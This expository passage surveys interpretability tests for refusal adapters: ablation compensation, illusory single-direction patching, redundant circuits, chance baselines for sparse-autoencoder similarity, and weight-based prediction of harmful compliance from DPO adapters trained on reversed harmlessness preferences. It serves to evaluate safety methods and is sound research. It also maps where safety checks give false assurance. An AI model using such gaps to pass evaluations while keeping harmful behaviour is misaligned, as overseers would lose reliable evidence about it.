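If a refusal circuit adds 3 to the refusal score and other components compensate for 70 percent of its loss, ablating the circuit lowers the score by only 0.9. A developer might wrongly conclude that the adapter doesn't use the circuit. To check, the developer can repeat the ablation while holding all later layers at their pre-ablation activity. This measures the circuit's direct effect, which would be the full 3 if the circuit writes its signal straight to the output. A large direct effect with a small overall effect suggests that other components are compensating.

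Measuring only direct effects misses a circuit that works by triggering later components, so the developer needs both measurements. The developer also needs to know which later layers change, because if the compensation disappears when the adapters in those layers are off, it came from the adapter and not from the base model.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers often patch one direction of a component's activity instead of all of it, hoping to isolate a single signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

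0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero. In a run with x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in activity from a run with x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch splits this difference between the first and second units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This exactly matches the output of the x = 5 run, even though the patched direction plays no part in the network's normal computation.

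Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Patching one direction in an MLP layer removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer strengthened that preference by 8 percent. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

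Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the check can also reject a correct direction. When they applied it to the toy network's third unit, which carries the signal, dropping the part that the output weights ignore reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8. They also rejected the word "illusion", because the unused route is a real property of the network.

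The objection weakens the check, but the original warning still applies to claims about what a model normally does. No ordinary input to the toy network activates the second unit, so the successful patch isn't evidence that the network uses it. The unused route does matter for claims about what the network could be made to do. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights, the kind a rank-one adapter makes. A safety adapter could therefore produce refusals through a route that the base model never used. Patching whole components before single directions, as in the GPT-2 comparison, helps expose such cases.

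### Several circuits that do the same job

A test can also fail because it assumes that each behaviour has only one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was so small, with two hidden layers of three units, that they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Nobody can count circuits in a language model this way, but larger networks in the same study tended to have more explanations.

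If an adapted model still refuses after the developer disables one refusal circuit, the adapter might be using another one that the base model already had. The developer can repeat the test with several independently found circuits, or limit the conclusion to the components tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which probes, circuit searches and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends comparing results with those from the same analysis on a randomised network. For an adapter, a closer comparison would keep the base model and replace the adapter with a random one that matches its strength in each layer. Comparing with an adapter trained on harmless data would also help to show which findings are specific to refusal.

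### A similarity score without the right baseline

A study of LoRA adapters shows that results can depend heavily on the comparison. It used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a large set of directions, called features, and describe a model's activity at any moment as a sum of a few of them.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) studied adapters for Gemma-2-9B trained on general instructions. For each adapter, the study trained autoencoders at six layers on the difference between the adapted and base models' activations. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The study then matched every direction in an adapter's dictionary with the most similar one in a dictionary for the base model. The average cosine of these best matches was about 0.071. The paper describes this as weak but real alignment, because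 it is slightly above the value of about zero expected for random directions.

Zero is the average for one random pair, but the study picked the best of 16,384. The level to expect by chance follows in three steps:

1. As Patrawala and colleagues note, the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a variance of 1/d. Its standard deviation here is 1/√3,584 = 0.0167.
2. The best of 16,384 cosines is below z standard deviations with probability Φ(z)^16,384, where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number is below z. Setting this to one half gives Φ(z) = 0.99996, so z = 3.93.
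3. The median best match is therefore 3.93 × 0.0167 = 0.066. The mean is also about 0.066.

The study's medians range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so a typical direction from an adapter's dictionary matched the base model's dictionary about as well as a random direction would. The mean is a little higher, at least partly because 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the directions had a match above 0.3.

The study also reports an average angle of about 74 degrees between the main 256 dimensions of the two dictionaries as evidence that they are separate. But two random 256-dimensional subspaces of this space are about 77 degrees apart on average, so the dictionaries were slightly closer than chance.

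The chance-level matches do not establish the study's broader conclusion that tools built for the base model could miss what an adapter does. Two dictionaries trained separately on the base model might match poorly too, and Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks this comparison. Directions that barely moved from their random starting points during training would also match at chance level. The adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so the study could not link any feature to a change in behaviour.

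### Predicting harm from an adapter's weights

Judging an adapter from its weights alone would take much less compute than running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried this with 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an aligned model. Ten "healthy" adapters came from SFT on good answers. Eight came from DPO on reversed harmlessness preferences, so that training favoured the more harmful answer, and six from DPO on reversed helpfulness preferences. Another ten were made by inserting steering directions into the weights without training, and four were left over from an earlier experiment.

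Paul described each adapter by its singular values, how evenly its strength was spread over them, and how closely its main directions matched the average healthy adapter's. A simple classifier using these features separated healthy from DPO adapters perfectly and could distinguish the two kinds of DPO adapter. With the harmlessness adapters, the model complied with 26.6 percent of 330 harmful requests, compared with 11.2 percent for the healthy ones. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72.

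Paul points out that this correlation mostly reflects the gap between the healthy and DPO groups. All the healthy adapters came from SFT, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm. The adapters with reversed helpfulness got scores near the maximum, yet the model complied with only 15.3 percent of harmful requests. Comparing the two kinds of DPO adapter removes the difference in training method, but that comparison used only five test adapters. All the DPO runs also shared a random seed and differed mainly in length and in which preferences were reversed, so the test adapters may have closely resembled those used to train the classifier.

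The method did not generalise to the steering adapters. The classifier rated every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. The steering adapters had destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text, so this failure may be weak evidence about other methods that do work. (The automatic safety judge labelled 99.4 percent of their output unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 responses.) But the classifier is unsafe to use on an adapter of unknown origin, because it can rate a broken adapter as healthy.

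When adapters are all trained with the same known method, their weights may help a developer decide which ones to examine first. But Paul did not test any adapters trained to make a base model refuse, and the features don't show which circuits an adapter uses.

### What no finite set of tests can establish

One harmful answer with the adapter on proves that the model can still produce such answers, while any number of refusals can only put an upper limit on how often it does. If a model refuses all 300 randomly chosen requests, the true rate of compliance could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to requests drawn from the same source, and an attacker can use other requests.

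The same holds for tests inside the network. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP blocks, which can be patched in about 18 billion billion combinations, not counting patches to single heads, neurons or directions. Even if none of the patches tried makes the adapted model answer, another might. Only a proof covering every possible input could rule this out, and it would hold only while the weights stay the same.
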